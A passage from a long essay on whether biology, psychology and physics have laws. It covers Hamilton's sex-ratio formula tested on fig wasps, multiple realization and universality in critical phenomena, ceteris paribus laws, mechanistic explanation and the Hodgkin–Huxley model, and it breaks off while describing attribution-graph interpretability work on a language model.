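where f is a force towards better performance, M rescales it, b covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In plain gradient descent, f is the downhill slope of the loss and M is the learning rate. The one-parameter network described earlier began with a force of 16 and a learning rate of 0.1, so its first step was 1.6. In natural selection, M describes how the traits vary and f how fitness depends on them. Frank states that the law is not an empirical hypothesis. It shows that selection and gradient descent have the same form, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't predict what any particular network will learn.

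### Predicting the share of sons

In a few problems, biologists can calculate fitness without measuring it. The best-known problem is why most species produce about as many males as females. Darwin suggested an answer in 1871 and withdrew it in the next edition of his book. Sober credits Carl Düsing with a mathematical model in 1884 and Ronald Fisher with adding, in 1930, the idea of the resources parents use to raise their young.

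Fisher's argument starts with a case where males are rarer at birth. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the average male will have more offspring than the average female. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread until males are no longer rare. The reverse happens if females are rarer. The only stable outcome is for parents to put equal effort into the two sexes, which means equal numbers if sons and daughters take the same effort to raise. This holds even if a few males do most of the mating.

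Hamilton (1967) noticed that this argument assumes males compete for mates across the whole population, which they don't in many insects and mites. Suppose that n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place, the offspring mate there, and only the mated daughters leave. When n is small, a mother's sons compete largely with one another.

Hamilton measured a mother's success by the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. Let x be the share of sons that every mother produces, and suppose one mother replaces a daughter with a son. The new son can expect (1 − x)/x mates, because that is how many females there are for each male. Against this, his mother has lost one daughter, and her other sons lose 1/(nx) matings between them, because they have one more rival and one fewer female. The swap neither helps nor harms her when

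(1 − x)/x = 1 + 1/(nx),

which gives

x = (n − 1)/2n.

With two mothers, the best share of sons is 25 percent. Each male then has three mates on average, and an extra son's three matings exactly make up for the daughter he replaces and the two matings his brothers lose. With ten mothers the best share is 45 percent, and with very many it approaches Fisher's half. With one mother the formula gives zero, which Hamilton took to mean that she should produce only enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

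Hamilton's derivation was approximate, and *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio* (Taylor and Bulmer, 1980) later gave a more careful one. But Hamilton had already listed about two dozen insects and mites in which brothers usually mate with sisters and males are scarce. In the mite *Acarophenax tribolii*, a typical brood of 14 contains one male, and mating takes place inside the mother. In one bark beetle species that mates before leaving home, only 21 of 196 beetles were male. In other bark beetles, a male flies to a new tree and attracts as many as eight females, but the sexes are still about equal in number at birth. Fisher's argument predicts this equal ratio, because those males compete with males from elsewhere.

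### How well fig wasps fit the formula

Hamilton knew of these cases when he published, so his formula did not predict them in advance. Fig wasps have provided stricter tests. One or a few females crawl into a fig and lay their eggs. Their sons mate inside the fig, often with their sisters, before the females leave. Researchers can put a chosen number of mothers into a fig, wait for the offspring and compare the share of males with the share the formula predicts.

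The formula first needs a correction for inbreeding. A wasp's fertilized eggs become daughters and her unfertilized eggs become sons. Inbreeding makes a mother more closely related to her daughters but not to her sons, so selection favours still more daughters. If every fig has n mothers, the best share of sons becomes

x = (n − 1)/2n × (4n − 2)/(4n − 1).

For two mothers this is 3/14, or about 21 percent instead of 25. For ten it is about 44 percent instead of 45, and for one it is still zero. When the number of mothers varies from fig to fig, the second fraction depends on how inbred the species is overall, so more inbred species should produce a smaller proportion of sons for any given number of mothers.

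Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, compared the corrected formula with 36 sets of data from 25 species. They found that the share of males almost always rises with the number of mothers, but by less than the formula predicts. Frank (1985), in *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II*, had also found fewer males than the existing models predicted, and so had Hamilton in his own fig wasp data. The formula appears to fit very well when it is compared with typical figures instead. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives these as about 10 percent males with one mother, 25 percent with two and 40 percent with four, levelling off at around 50 percent. The species-by-species comparison is the better test, because a typical figure can hide errors in both directions.

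Some of the mismatch may come from counting adults, because the theory predicts the sex ratio among eggs. In *Ceratosolen fusciceps*, an estimated 23 percent of males die during development, compared with less than 7 percent of females. Selection for an exact ratio may also be weak. In Greeff and Kjellberg's example, two mothers share a fig, each lays 210 eggs, and the best number of sons is 45. A mother who has anywhere from 42 to 48 sons loses only about a thousandth of her fitness. By contrast, if every other mother produces equal numbers of sons and daughters, a mother alone in a fig has 80 percent higher fitness if only 10 percent of her offspring are sons. So it makes sense that wasps shift their sex ratios in the predicted direction more reliably than they match the exact prediction.

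Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, offer a simpler explanation for the rise. They killed mothers of five species after an hour of laying and found that 66 to 70 percent of the offspring were male, compared with 14 to 21 percent when mothers laid for their whole lives. The mothers lay mostly sons first, so if crowding makes each one lay fewer eggs, the share of sons goes up even if no mother responds to her rivals. This can't be the whole explanation for every species, because in two species mothers had more sons when they were with other females that researchers had prevented from reproducing.

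A fixed laying order weakens the evidence for precise adjustment, because it would make the share of sons rise with crowding even if Hamilton's formula were somewhat wrong. It doesn't refute his theory, since selection could have produced either behaviour.

### Mayr's doubts and a different aim for theory

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought biology was too varied and too historical to have theories like those in physics. Philip Ball summarizes Mayr's 2004 book *What Makes Biology Unique* in his Nautilus article *Why Physics Is Not a Discipline*. According to Mayr, physics deals with sharply defined, unchanging kinds of things, such as electrons. It is deterministic, explains things by their components and has universal laws. In biology, chance and history undermine such laws, and the parts of organisms, unlike electrons, have functions.

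Ball objects that quantum theory and chaos don't fit this picture of physics. He also cites a general result in biology from Peter Schuster, Manfred Eigen and their colleagues, who found that the information in a genome stays stable only if the rate of copying errors is below a threshold. Above it, a species loses its genetic identity, a change that Eigen considers entirely analogous to melting.

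Hamilton's formula is a good reply to Mayr's point about variety. Wasps and mites differ in many ways, but the formula leaves out nearly all of them and still explains why both have so few sons. Mayr's point still applies when someone wants an exact number. A lone fig wasp needs enough sons to mate with her daughters and dig them out of the fig. A single male of *Kradibia tentacularis* releases the females only 63 percent of the time, and nobody could derive that figure from the theory of selection.

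Krakauer, Collins and colleagues (2011), in *The challenges and scope of theoretical biology*, agree that biological theories have rarely been as general or as predictive as physical ones. One reason they give is that biological processes at different scales affect one another. An astronomer can ignore nuclear forces when calculating an orbit, but genes affect social behaviour and social behaviour affects which genes are active. They think biology has had similar, though more modest, success in only a few areas, including population genetics and the scaling of metabolism with body size, where the variables are simple, such as the frequency of an allele or the mass of an animal.

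They use "theory" for something that explains by deduction from mechanisms and applies in many different situations. Physicists derive the pendulum formula from Newton's theory, but biologists seldom derive their models from a theory of this kind. Population genetics may be an exception. Hamilton's formula is also close to what they mean, since it applies the logic of selection to a particular way of mating.

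Krakauer and colleagues suggest that theories of life may consist partly of rules, rather than simply follow the model of physics. Organic chemists, for example, predict new compounds from rules about reactions and seldom solve the underlying quantum mechanics. Krakauer and colleagues also think findings in biology can generalize because all life shares ancestors, so a mechanism found in a fly or a sea urchin is likely to exist in many other species. They want a theory to provide understanding as well as prediction, and they warn that machine learning could let biologists predict and control living things without knowing why their methods work.

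### Selection theory and the four marks

The Price equation has wider scope than Newton's mechanics, since it applies to any two collections whose members can be matched up, and it can be derived in a few lines. It has this scope because it assumes almost nothing, and for the same reason it makes no predictions. No biological circumstance could make it false, so it has no limits of validity like those of the pendulum formula.

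Sex-ratio theory has a better claim to all four marks. It covers far fewer phenomena than Newton's theory, but it applies to a great many species. Hamilton derived the formula from a few assumptions about inheritance and mating, and it correctly predicted the direction of later results, though its numbers are only roughly right. Its limits are also clear. For example, Fisher's argument doesn't apply to a gene on the Y chromosome, which in many species passes only from father to son and so gains nothing from daughters. Hamilton calculated what would happen if one male in a thousand had a Y chromosome that made the sperm carrying it always reach the egg first, and each female had two offspring. He found that the expected number of females would be less than one by the fifteenth generation.

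## The view that laws come in degrees, in physics as elsewhere

Hamilton's formula applies to wasps, mites and beetles with very different bodies. Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences* that this is normal outside physics. The special sciences, meaning all sciences except fundamental physics, have their own laws because they group together things that physics does not.

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. When coins of the same face value contain different amounts of silver, people spend the ones with less silver and keep the others. Fodor accepts that every payment is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. But some people pay with strings of shell beads, some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. Turning Gresham's law into a law of physics would require a physical description that fits all of these and every other kind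 of money people could have invented. That description would be a long list joined by "or", and no law of physics is about the things on such a list.

Philosophers call this multiple realization. Fodor expected to find it in psychology too, since different nervous systems might do the same job in different ways, and a computer might do it without neurons. He also used it to explain why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. If money can take many physical forms, a law about money may fail for a few of them. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each form as a separate kind, but then they would have no generalizations about money left.

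### Kim's objection

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that if the physical forms are so different, we have little reason to expect them all to obey one law.

Kim's comparison is with jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people examine millions of pieces of jade, find them all green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none that nephrite is. "Jade is green" therefore combines two laws, and evidence for one does not support the other.

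Pain may be like jade, which is two different minerals under one name. If pain has one physical basis in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, then an experiment on human pain is no guide to Martian pain, and psychology would break up into a separate science for each kind of body. Kim did not think this would make psychology a pseudoscience. Human brains are probably similar enough to support a science of human psychology, which neurobiology could explain.

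In his defence against Kim, Fodor asked "So then, why is there anything except physics?" and admitted that he didn't know. Loewer (2009) took the question as a title. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro reject the question's premise, holding that the evidence for multiple realization is much weaker than Fodor assumed. But physics itself has cases in which very different materials obey the same law, and physicists can explain why.

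### Why a fluid behaves like a magnet

Below about 31°C, carbon dioxide under pressure can exist as a liquid and a less dense gas side by side. Their densities get closer as the temperature rises and become equal at 31°C and 73 atmospheres, which is carbon dioxide's critical point. According to *Introduction to renormalization*, the term "critical point" goes back to Thomas Andrews, who studied this one in 1869.

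Some magnets have a critical point that looks quite unrelated. In iron difluoride, the atoms act as tiny magnets that point up or down along a single axis. When the crystal is cold they form a regular pattern. Heat weakens the pattern, which disappears at a critical temperature, T꜀. Just below T꜀, both materials follow the formula

order ∝ (T꜀ − T)^β,

where "order" means the difference in density for the fluid and the strength of the pattern for the magnet. The exponent β is about 0.326 in both. When the temperature gets eight times closer to T꜀, the order falls by about half. The two materials have different critical temperatures and different forces between their atoms, yet they share this exponent and several others. Physicists call this universality.

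Leo Kadanoff proposed an explanation in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson turned it into a method of calculation, the renormalization group, in the early 1970s. It is easiest to follow in the Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down. Neighbouring arrows tend to agree, and heat tends to scramble them. The same grid can represent a fluid, if "up" stands for a small region crowded with molecules and "down" for a nearly empty one. The procedure is as follows:

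1. Divide the grid into blocks two arrows wide, which in three dimensions contain eight arrows each.
2. Replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of its arrows do.
3. Work out how strongly the new arrows affect one another. New interactions usually appear at this step, for example between arrows that are not neighbours.
4. Shrink the picture until the new arrows are as close together as the old ones were, and start again.

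Exactly at T꜀, there are clusters of agreeing arrows of every size, so the picture keeps the same statistical character however often one repeats the procedure. Slightly away from T꜀ it changes, because in three dimensions each round has about the same effect as tripling the distance from T꜀. This number gives an exponent. Arrows are correlated over some typical distance, the correlation length, and each round halves that distance as measured in arrows. Tripling the distance from T꜀ must therefore halve the correlation length, so

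correlation length ∝ |T − T꜀|^(−ν), with ν = log 2 / log 3 ≈ 0.63.

Most other features of the interactions fade as the rounds go on. Even the slowest to fade keeps only about 56 percent of its size each round, so 0.3 percent remains after ten rounds. The fluid and the magnet begin with different small-scale details but end up with the same large-scale description. As *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) explains, the fading details can shift the critical temperature but not the exponents.

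The exponents still depend on the number of dimensions and on the symmetry of the order, such as whether the atomic magnets can point in only two directions. In ordinary iron they can point in any direction, so its exponents differ slightly from those of a material whose magnets have only two.

Rychkov (2025), in *Conformal bootstrap*, compares the theory with measurements. Experiments on fluids and on magnets like iron difluoride give ν as 0.63 ± 0.01. Renormalization gives 0.6292, computer simulations of the Ising model give 0.63002, and a newer method that relies on the symmetries of the critical point gives 0.62997097. The agreement is good, although the experiments are far less precise than the theory. In another class of materials, a very precise experiment on liquid helium disagrees with the theory in the fourth digit.

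Someone who has measured ν in carbon dioxide therefore has good reason to expect the same value in iron difluoride, an inference that Kim's argument would lead one to doubt. Kim could reply that the two materials are alike in the respects that matter. Franklin (2019), in *Universality Reduced*, explains the behaviour similarly, saying that the materials share a few features that are enough to produce it and that their differences are irrelevant to it.

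The philosopher Robert Batterman thinks no one could derive this explanation from the behaviour of the molecules, partly because it assumes an infinite correlation length, which no real sample has. Franklin regards the infinity as a convenient approximation, and thinks the molecules' behaviour explains why it works. At the critical point of a fluid, turning liquid into gas takes no extra energy, and a small change in pressure produces an enormous change in volume. Nothing stops bubbles from growing, so they form in all sizes. In some clear fluids, they scatter enough light to turn the fluid milky.

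Fodor could welcome this, since he thought reduction should explain how physical processes produce the regularities of the special sciences. But nobody has explained the regularities of money or pain as Wilson explained those of magnets. Even in physics, the argument works only near a critical point, where there are clusters of every size. Away from that point, carbon dioxide and iron difluoride have little in common.

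*Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (Woodward, 2023) offers a more general idea, which doesn't require a critical point. Small-scale details may affect an outcome, but only through a few large-scale quantities. The Navier–Stokes equations, for example, describe how a fluid flows, given its density, pressure, velocity and viscosity. Once these are fixed, rearranging the molecules makes no further difference to most of the large-scale flow. Woodward considers this independence a matter of degree. The equations need a value for the viscosity, which depends on the molecules. The classical theory of gases is less independent, because it wrongly predicts how much heat is needed to warm some gases, and only quantum mechanics corrects the error.

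### Other things being equal

Even if special sciences can have laws, those laws have exceptions. Economists hold that a rise in demand raises the price, but they add "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus* in Latin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law is false without this phrase, because prices sometimes fail to rise. But adding the phrase may make the law empty, if it then means only that a rise in demand raises the price except when it doesn't.

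*Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange, 2002) illustrates the danger with a runner, Jones, who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. Jones fails, despite good health and a dry track, and then protests that the race was on the third Sunday in March. If excuses like that count, no race could prove the claim wrong.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in the 1980s that physics has the same problem. Two electrically charged bodies, for example, don't move as Newton's law of gravitation alone predicts. She concluded that the law is true only when no other forces are acting, which is almost never.

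Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reply that the law of gravitation describes a force and does not by itself imply how anything moves. To predict a motion, a physicist has to add assumptions, such as that the bodies have no charge. If the prediction fails, an assumption was false and the law may still be true. Cartwright answers that only the total force on a body is real, so there is no separate gravitational force for the law to describe. Earman and colleagues object that a weighing scale measures that force. The total force on a person standing still on a scale is about zero, but the scale still registers their weight.

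Lange has some sympathy with Cartwright on this point. The energy in an electric field is proportional to the square of the field's strength. If two charges each produce a field of strength 1 in the same direction, the total strength is 2 and the energy is proportional to 2² = 4, but the two fields separately would give only 1² + 1² = 2. This suggests that only the total field is real, not its parts. Lange nevertheless agrees with Earman and colleagues that the law for electric forces needs no hedge about other forces.

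Earman and colleagues also deny that the more familiar hedged laws of physics raise a special problem. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to its rise in temperature unless someone hammers one end, a rigid case holds it in, or something else interferes. A physicist can replace this seemingly endless list of exceptions with one condition, that nothing outside puts stress on the bar. They add that this rule isn't a law, because it depends on the condition as well as on the laws. The same is true of Kepler's ellipses and free fall. Their reply defends the laws of fundamental physics, but it implies that much of ordinary physics, like biology, has useful generalizations that aren't laws.

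### Lange's defence of hedged laws

Lange thinks a hedge can have a clear meaning without a complete list of exceptions. Chemists have a law that every compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms replace some of its aluminium atoms at random. Some plastics are exceptions because their chains vary in length. DNA isn't quite like either, but a chemist can see that it breaks the law for similar reasons, since it varies in length and its subunits can replace one another. Jones, by contrast, has no such reasons for what he says about Sundays in March.

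Scientists also don't need to know every exception in advance. Under Boyle's law, the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant at a given temperature. Its discoverers did not know that molecules attract one another or take up space, both of which cause small errors. They only needed to know which disturbances were large and common enough to spoil the law for their purposes.

Lange's test for a law is what would have happened under other circumstances. His main example is a proposed law about islands,

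S = cA^z,

where A is an island's area, S is the number of species of some group that live there, and c and z are constants for that group and set of islands. If z is 0.3, an island ten times larger has about twice as many species. Large islands are easier for stray animals to reach, and their larger populations are less likely to die out by chance.

This law would fail if the Earth had no magnetic field, since cosmic rays might then have prevented life from arising. Lange replies that people who study island species don't ask about that, but about such things as how many species Montserrat would have if it were half as large. For Lange, a science has its own laws if some set of generalizations would remain reliable under every change that is consistent with the set and of interest to researchers in that science. Such laws could hold even if a law of physics failed. For example, if birds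 had organs that slightly weakened the pull of gravity, small islands would still be harder to find. Lange leaves open whether there are any laws about island species, since the number of species may depend on too many things for a simple formula to work.

### Degrees of stability and invariance

Lange still draws a sharp line between laws and accidents within each science, but Mitchell gives it up. She compares generalizations by how well they serve the main uses of laws, which are to predict, explain and intervene. Generalizations differ in stability, which depends on how widespread and lasting the conditions behind them are, and in strength, which ranges from slightly changing the probability of an outcome to guaranteeing it. She also considers how accurate, abstract and simple a generalization is, and whether people can manage to use it. Mitchell accepts Beatty's point that Mendel's law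 depends on how evolution happened to go, but she thinks physical laws also depend on conditions, which have been more stable.

Woodward grades generalizations by how invariant they are under intervention. An intervention changes one quantity without affecting the other by any separate route. This solves the flagpole problem, because making the pole taller lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by other means does not change the pole's height. For Woodward, a generalization must hold under at least some interventions to explain anything, and beyond that minimum it can hold under more or fewer of them.

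Hooke's law, one of Woodward's examples, states that the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the stretch. If one newton stretches a spring by one centimetre, two newtons will stretch it by two centimetres. The law stops holding when the pull is strong enough to bend the spring's wire out of shape. The table compares Hooke's law with Mendel's first law and with Coulomb's law, which Earman and colleagues treat as fundamental. Coulomb's law states that the electric force between two charges is proportional to the product of the charges divided by the square of the distance between them.

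| | Hooke's law | Mendel's first law | Coulomb's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes it survives | Small stretches of one spring | Different alleles, climates and, mostly, species | Different charges, distances, materials and places |
| Changes that break it | Stretching the spring too far | Genes that bias their own transmission | Rapid motion of the charges; distances far smaller than an atom |
| Conditions behind it | The structure of the metal | An evolved way of making eggs and sperm | None known to have changed since the early universe |
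| Strength | Gives a definite force | Gives a probability of one half | Gives a definite force |
| Constants to measure | One for each spring | None | One for the whole universe |

Coulomb's law does best on almost every row. Physicists have confirmed to about fifteen decimal places that the exponent of the distance is 2. But Hooke's law, also from physics, doesn't rank above Mendel's, from biology. Hooke's law gives a definite force where Mendel's gives only a probability, yet Mendel's has probably held in most sexual species for roughly a billion years. Engineers also have to measure the stiffness of each new spring, much as biologists, on Brandon's account, have to measure selection in each new population.

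Physicists can explain why so many objects obey Hooke's law, an advantage that the table leaves out. An object at rest is usually at a minimum of its energy, and close to a smooth minimum almost any energy curve looks like a parabola, ½kx², where x is the displacement and k the stiffness. The force is the slope of this curve, kx. This also explains why the law fails for large displacements, where the curve is no longer a parabola.

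Other parts of physics are less tidy. Physicists have the equations for turbulent flow, but engineers usually want only the average flow. The equations are hard to average because they contain products of velocities, and the average of a product isn't the product of the averages. If the velocity is 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the square of its average is 4, but the average of its square is 5. The difference comes from the fluctuations, so the averaged equation contains a new unknown. An equation for that unknown contains averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, the next contains four, and so on. Engineers end the series with approximate formulas and fit the constants to experiments. A formula that works well for flow along a flat wall may do badly for a jet, much as the constants for one group of islands may not suit another.

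On the graded view, such formulas are neither failed laws nor mere accidents. We can ask which changes a generalization about springs, genes or the loss of a neural network still holds under, and often find out by experiment, without first settling whether it holds by necessity.

Lange thinks this gives up too much. Suppose that all the wires on a table happen to be copper. If copper did not conduct electricity, all the wires would still be copper, but the law that copper conducts would have failed. The accident survives a change that the law doesn't, so laws don't, in any simple sense, survive more changes than accidents do. Woodward can answer that putting a steel wire on the table doesn't turn it into copper, so this accident fails even his minimum test. But the example shows that two generalizations may each survive changes that the other doesn't, and then neither Woodward nor Mitchell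 has a general rule for deciding which is more of a law.

Earman and colleagues object instead that a hedged generalization, taken as a plain statement of fact, can't be tested. They would rather say that psychology and economics have no laws than lower the standard for a law. They don't regard this as an insult to those sciences, because they don't think a science has to resemble physics.

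## The view that biology and psychology explain by finding mechanisms

In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), the philosopher Robert Cummins accepts that psychology has laws of a kind but denies that they explain anything. He argues that a law describes what happens, which scientists then have to explain.

One of his examples comes from physics. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen gives off:

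wavelength = 364.56 × n²/(n² − 4) nanometres,

where n is 3, 4, 5 and so on. For n = 3 the formula gives 656.2, a red line, and for n = 4 it gives 486.1, a blue-green one. It predicts where the lines are, but nobody thinks it explains why they are there. Many philosophers treat Balmer's formula as an exception and look for whatever makes other laws explanatory. Cummins suspects that there is nothing to find. He compares explanation by laws to the doctors in Molière's play who say that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Psychologists, he points out, usually call their laws "effects", which is also what physicists call a regularity that still needs explaining.

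Hempel and Oppenheim treated explanation and prediction as the same argument made at different times. Cummins separates them. We understand why a falling leaf swirls but can't predict its path, and people predicted the tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them. Cummins goes too far when he adds that Newton's explanation didn't improve the predictions, since modern tide tables rely on the periods of the sun's and moon's motions. But the old tables did work without any explanation.

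Newton's laws of motion apply to everything that moves, whatever it is made of, but psychology's laws apply only to things built in a certain way, as do facts about livers or car engines. People want an explanation of how an engine's parts make it run, not a set of axioms for its behaviour, and Cummins thinks psychologists should want the same kind of explanation for the mind.

### Breaking a capacity into simpler ones

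Cummins thinks psychologists mainly have to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. He illustrates the difference between a capacity and an effect with two machines that multiply. One works digit by digit, as children learn to do at school. The other adds the same number over and over, so it takes twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. Both have the capacity to multiply and give the same answers, but the second machine's timing is an effect that provides a clue to how it works. Cummins thinks many psychological effects are like this timing pattern, of little interest in themselves but useful as evidence of how a capacity works. They can also mislead, because a third machine could work digit by digit and delay its answers to match the second machine's timing.

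Cummins explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler capacities and describing how they are organized. Someone who multiplies 27 by 32 on paper works out 2 × 27 = 54 and 3 × 27 = 81, writes the 81 one place to the left, and adds the two to get 864. This requires only multiplying and adding single digits and following a rule about where to write them. Cummins considers such an explanation more interesting when the simpler capacities are much less sophisticated than the one they explain and differ from it in kind.

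The analysis might describe a way to multiply that this person doesn't use. To rule that out, psychologists eventually have to find what carries out each step in the brain. Cummins saw a similar problem with neural networks, long before the current ones existed. He wrote that one can train a network to do something nobody knows how to program, and afterwards have little idea how the network does it.

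### Parts and activities

In the same year, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, gave an account of explanation in molecular biology and neuroscience that defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". When a cell copies its DNA, for example, the entities include the two strands and their bases, and the activities include unwinding and bonding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this definition among the three most cited.

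Machamer and colleagues think the traditional idea of a universal law has few applications in these sciences. No law describes how proteins bind to stretches of DNA. Yet biologists can say, for example, that if one base in a gene had been different, the cell would have made a protein that binds more tightly. Philosophers usually expect laws to support such claims, but here knowing the mechanism is enough.

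Every description of a mechanism stops at some level of detail. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules, ions and chemical bonds, and rarely describe the quantum mechanics that explains the bonds. Machamer and colleagues call a description a sketch if it has gaps that nobody can yet fill, and a schema if it is abstract but biologists know how to fill in the details for a particular case.

A description without obvious gaps can still be wrong. In 1954 James Watson proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes along its length, and that each kind of amino acid fits into its own kind of hole. The amino acids would then link up in the right order to make a protein. But most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and biologists found that this RNA was very similar in species whose DNA was very different, so it couldn't have the right holes for so many different proteins. The order comes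 from messenger RNA, which is a copy of the gene. Its bases pair with those of smaller RNA molecules that carry the amino acids. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, says that a proposal like Watson's describes how something might work, but an explanation has to describe how it actually works.

### The nerve impulse

The best-known equations in neuroscience come from the study of how nerves carry signals. The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 70 millivolts lower in voltage than the outside. During an impulse the voltage shoots up above zero and falls back within a few thousandths of a second. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, studied this in a giant nerve fibre of the squid. They used a feedback circuit to hold the voltage steady while they measured the current through the fibre's membrane. In modern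 notation, their main equation is

current = C × dV/dt + g₁(V − V₁) + g₂(V − V₂) + g₃(V − V₃).

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, where V is the voltage and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium and all other ions. Each g is a conductance, which measures how easily those ions cross the membrane, and V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the voltages at which the three currents would stop.

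The sodium and potassium conductances change with the voltage. For potassium, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote

g₂ = G₂n⁴, with dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where G₂ is the largest possible conductance, n is a number between 0 and 1, and α and β depend on the voltage. In one resting fibre α was 0.21 and β was 0.70 per millisecond. At a steady voltage n settles at α/(α + β), which here is 0.23. When they raised the voltage by 25 millivolts, α became 0.90 and β 0.43, so n moved towards 0.68. This makes n⁴, and with it the potassium conductance, more than 70 times larger. The fourth power also accounts for a delay in their recordings, because when n is halfway to its new value, n⁴ is only a fifth of the way up.

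The sodium conductance is G₁m³h. When the voltage rises, m increases quickly and h decreases slowly. An impulse starts when a small rise in voltage increases m and lets in some sodium, whose positive charge raises the voltage further and lets in more. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium, and n rises, which lets potassium flow out until the voltage is low again.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted all their constants to recordings made at fixed voltages. Without adjusting those constants, they calculated what a fibre would do when its voltage was free to change, and got the shape, size and speed of the impulse roughly right. They also predicted that a fibre would fire only if its voltage rose by at least about 6 millivolts, while the measured figure was about 8. Their calculated exchange of potassium was too large, and they had no satisfactory explanation for that.

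### What the discovery of channels added

Hodgkin and Huxley didn't know how the ions crossed the membrane. Huxley (2002) recalled that they spent much of the time from 1946 to 1948 speculating about it. They originally thought that a negatively charged carrier molecule ferried sodium across. If so, raising the voltage should first have produced a large outward current as the carriers moved inwards, but their recordings showed no such current.

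They did learn something about whatever controlled the flow. If the controlling part carried a single electric charge, the sodium conductance could grow at most 2.7-fold for every 25 millivolts at room temperature. They found that the conductance could grow that much in 4 millivolts, so the controlling part had to behave as though it had about six charges. To explain the fourth power, they suggested that potassium could cross only where four similar particles were all in the right position, but they warned that this picture was unlikely to be correct. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that none of their 1952 papers mentions ion channels.

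Channels are proteins with a pore that lets through one kind of ion. According to *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed their existence in 1976 by patch clamping, and Roderick MacKinnon's group crystallized a potassium channel in 1998. Machamer and colleagues describe how a sodium channel opens. Part of the protein is shaped like a corkscrew, with positive charges along it. A rise in voltage pushes these charges outwards, the corkscrew turns, and the protein changes shape, opening a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then move into the pore, and their charges let sodium through but keep other ions out.

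The potassium channels that respond to voltage turned out to have four similar subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, much like the four imagined particles. Sodium channels also have four such parts, but the sodium equation contains a third power. It fitted well even though it didn't match the structure. Biologists who know the channels also know how to change an impulse. Pufferfish poison, for example, paralyses its victims by plugging the pore of the sodium channel. In the equations this means setting G₁ to zero, but nobody could have used them to find out which molecule to plug.

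### Whether the equations explained the impulse

In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver argues that the model, like Balmer's formula, explained nothing until biologists discovered the mechanism. The model derives the nerve impulse from laws of physics and chemistry and conditions in the nerve, so it seems an ideal example for anyone who thinks explanations are deductions from laws. But Craver points out that Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that very different equations would probably have worked just as well, and that their success was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. They thought a fifth or sixth power might fit the potassium data better than the fourth power they used, but not by enough to justify the complication.

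Other philosophers disagree. Arnon Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?*, argues that the model leaves out the molecules on purpose and explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, argues that the equations are causal and in an important sense explanatory, and that Craver's side has misread the 1952 paper. The 1952 paper gives Pence some support, because just after the passage that Craver relies on, Hodgkin and Huxley say that changes in permeability of the kind they measured are "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had calculated.

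Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, remove much of this disagreement by distinguishing between explaining an event and explaining the regularity that a law describes. Suppose Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain why the balloon popped, because it shows what difference the heating made. But it can't explain why gases expand when heated, since that is the regularity it describes. Similarly, Hodgkin and Huxley's equations explain why a nerve fibre fired after its voltage rose by 10 millivolts and would not have fired after a rise of 2. They also explain the impulse by two successive flows of ions, which are real parts of the mechanism. But the ion channels, not the equations, explain why the conductances depend on voltage as they do.

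### Tracing the steps of a language model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for mechanisms inside trained neural networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare their position to a biologist's, because a simple training process has produced something intricate. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

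A language model of this type, a transformer, has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one word to another, and the layers between them process the information at each word. These processing layers consist of units called neurons, and a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor candidate for a part with one job. Lindsey and colleagues therefore use a substitute, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes. They build what they call an attribution graph in four steps:

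1. They train a second network to reproduce what the processing layers do, using 30 million "features" of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.
2. They run a prompt through this replacement, keep the original model's attention fixed, and add a correction wherever the replacement's values differ from the original's.
3. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final output, and draw the features as points with arrows between them.
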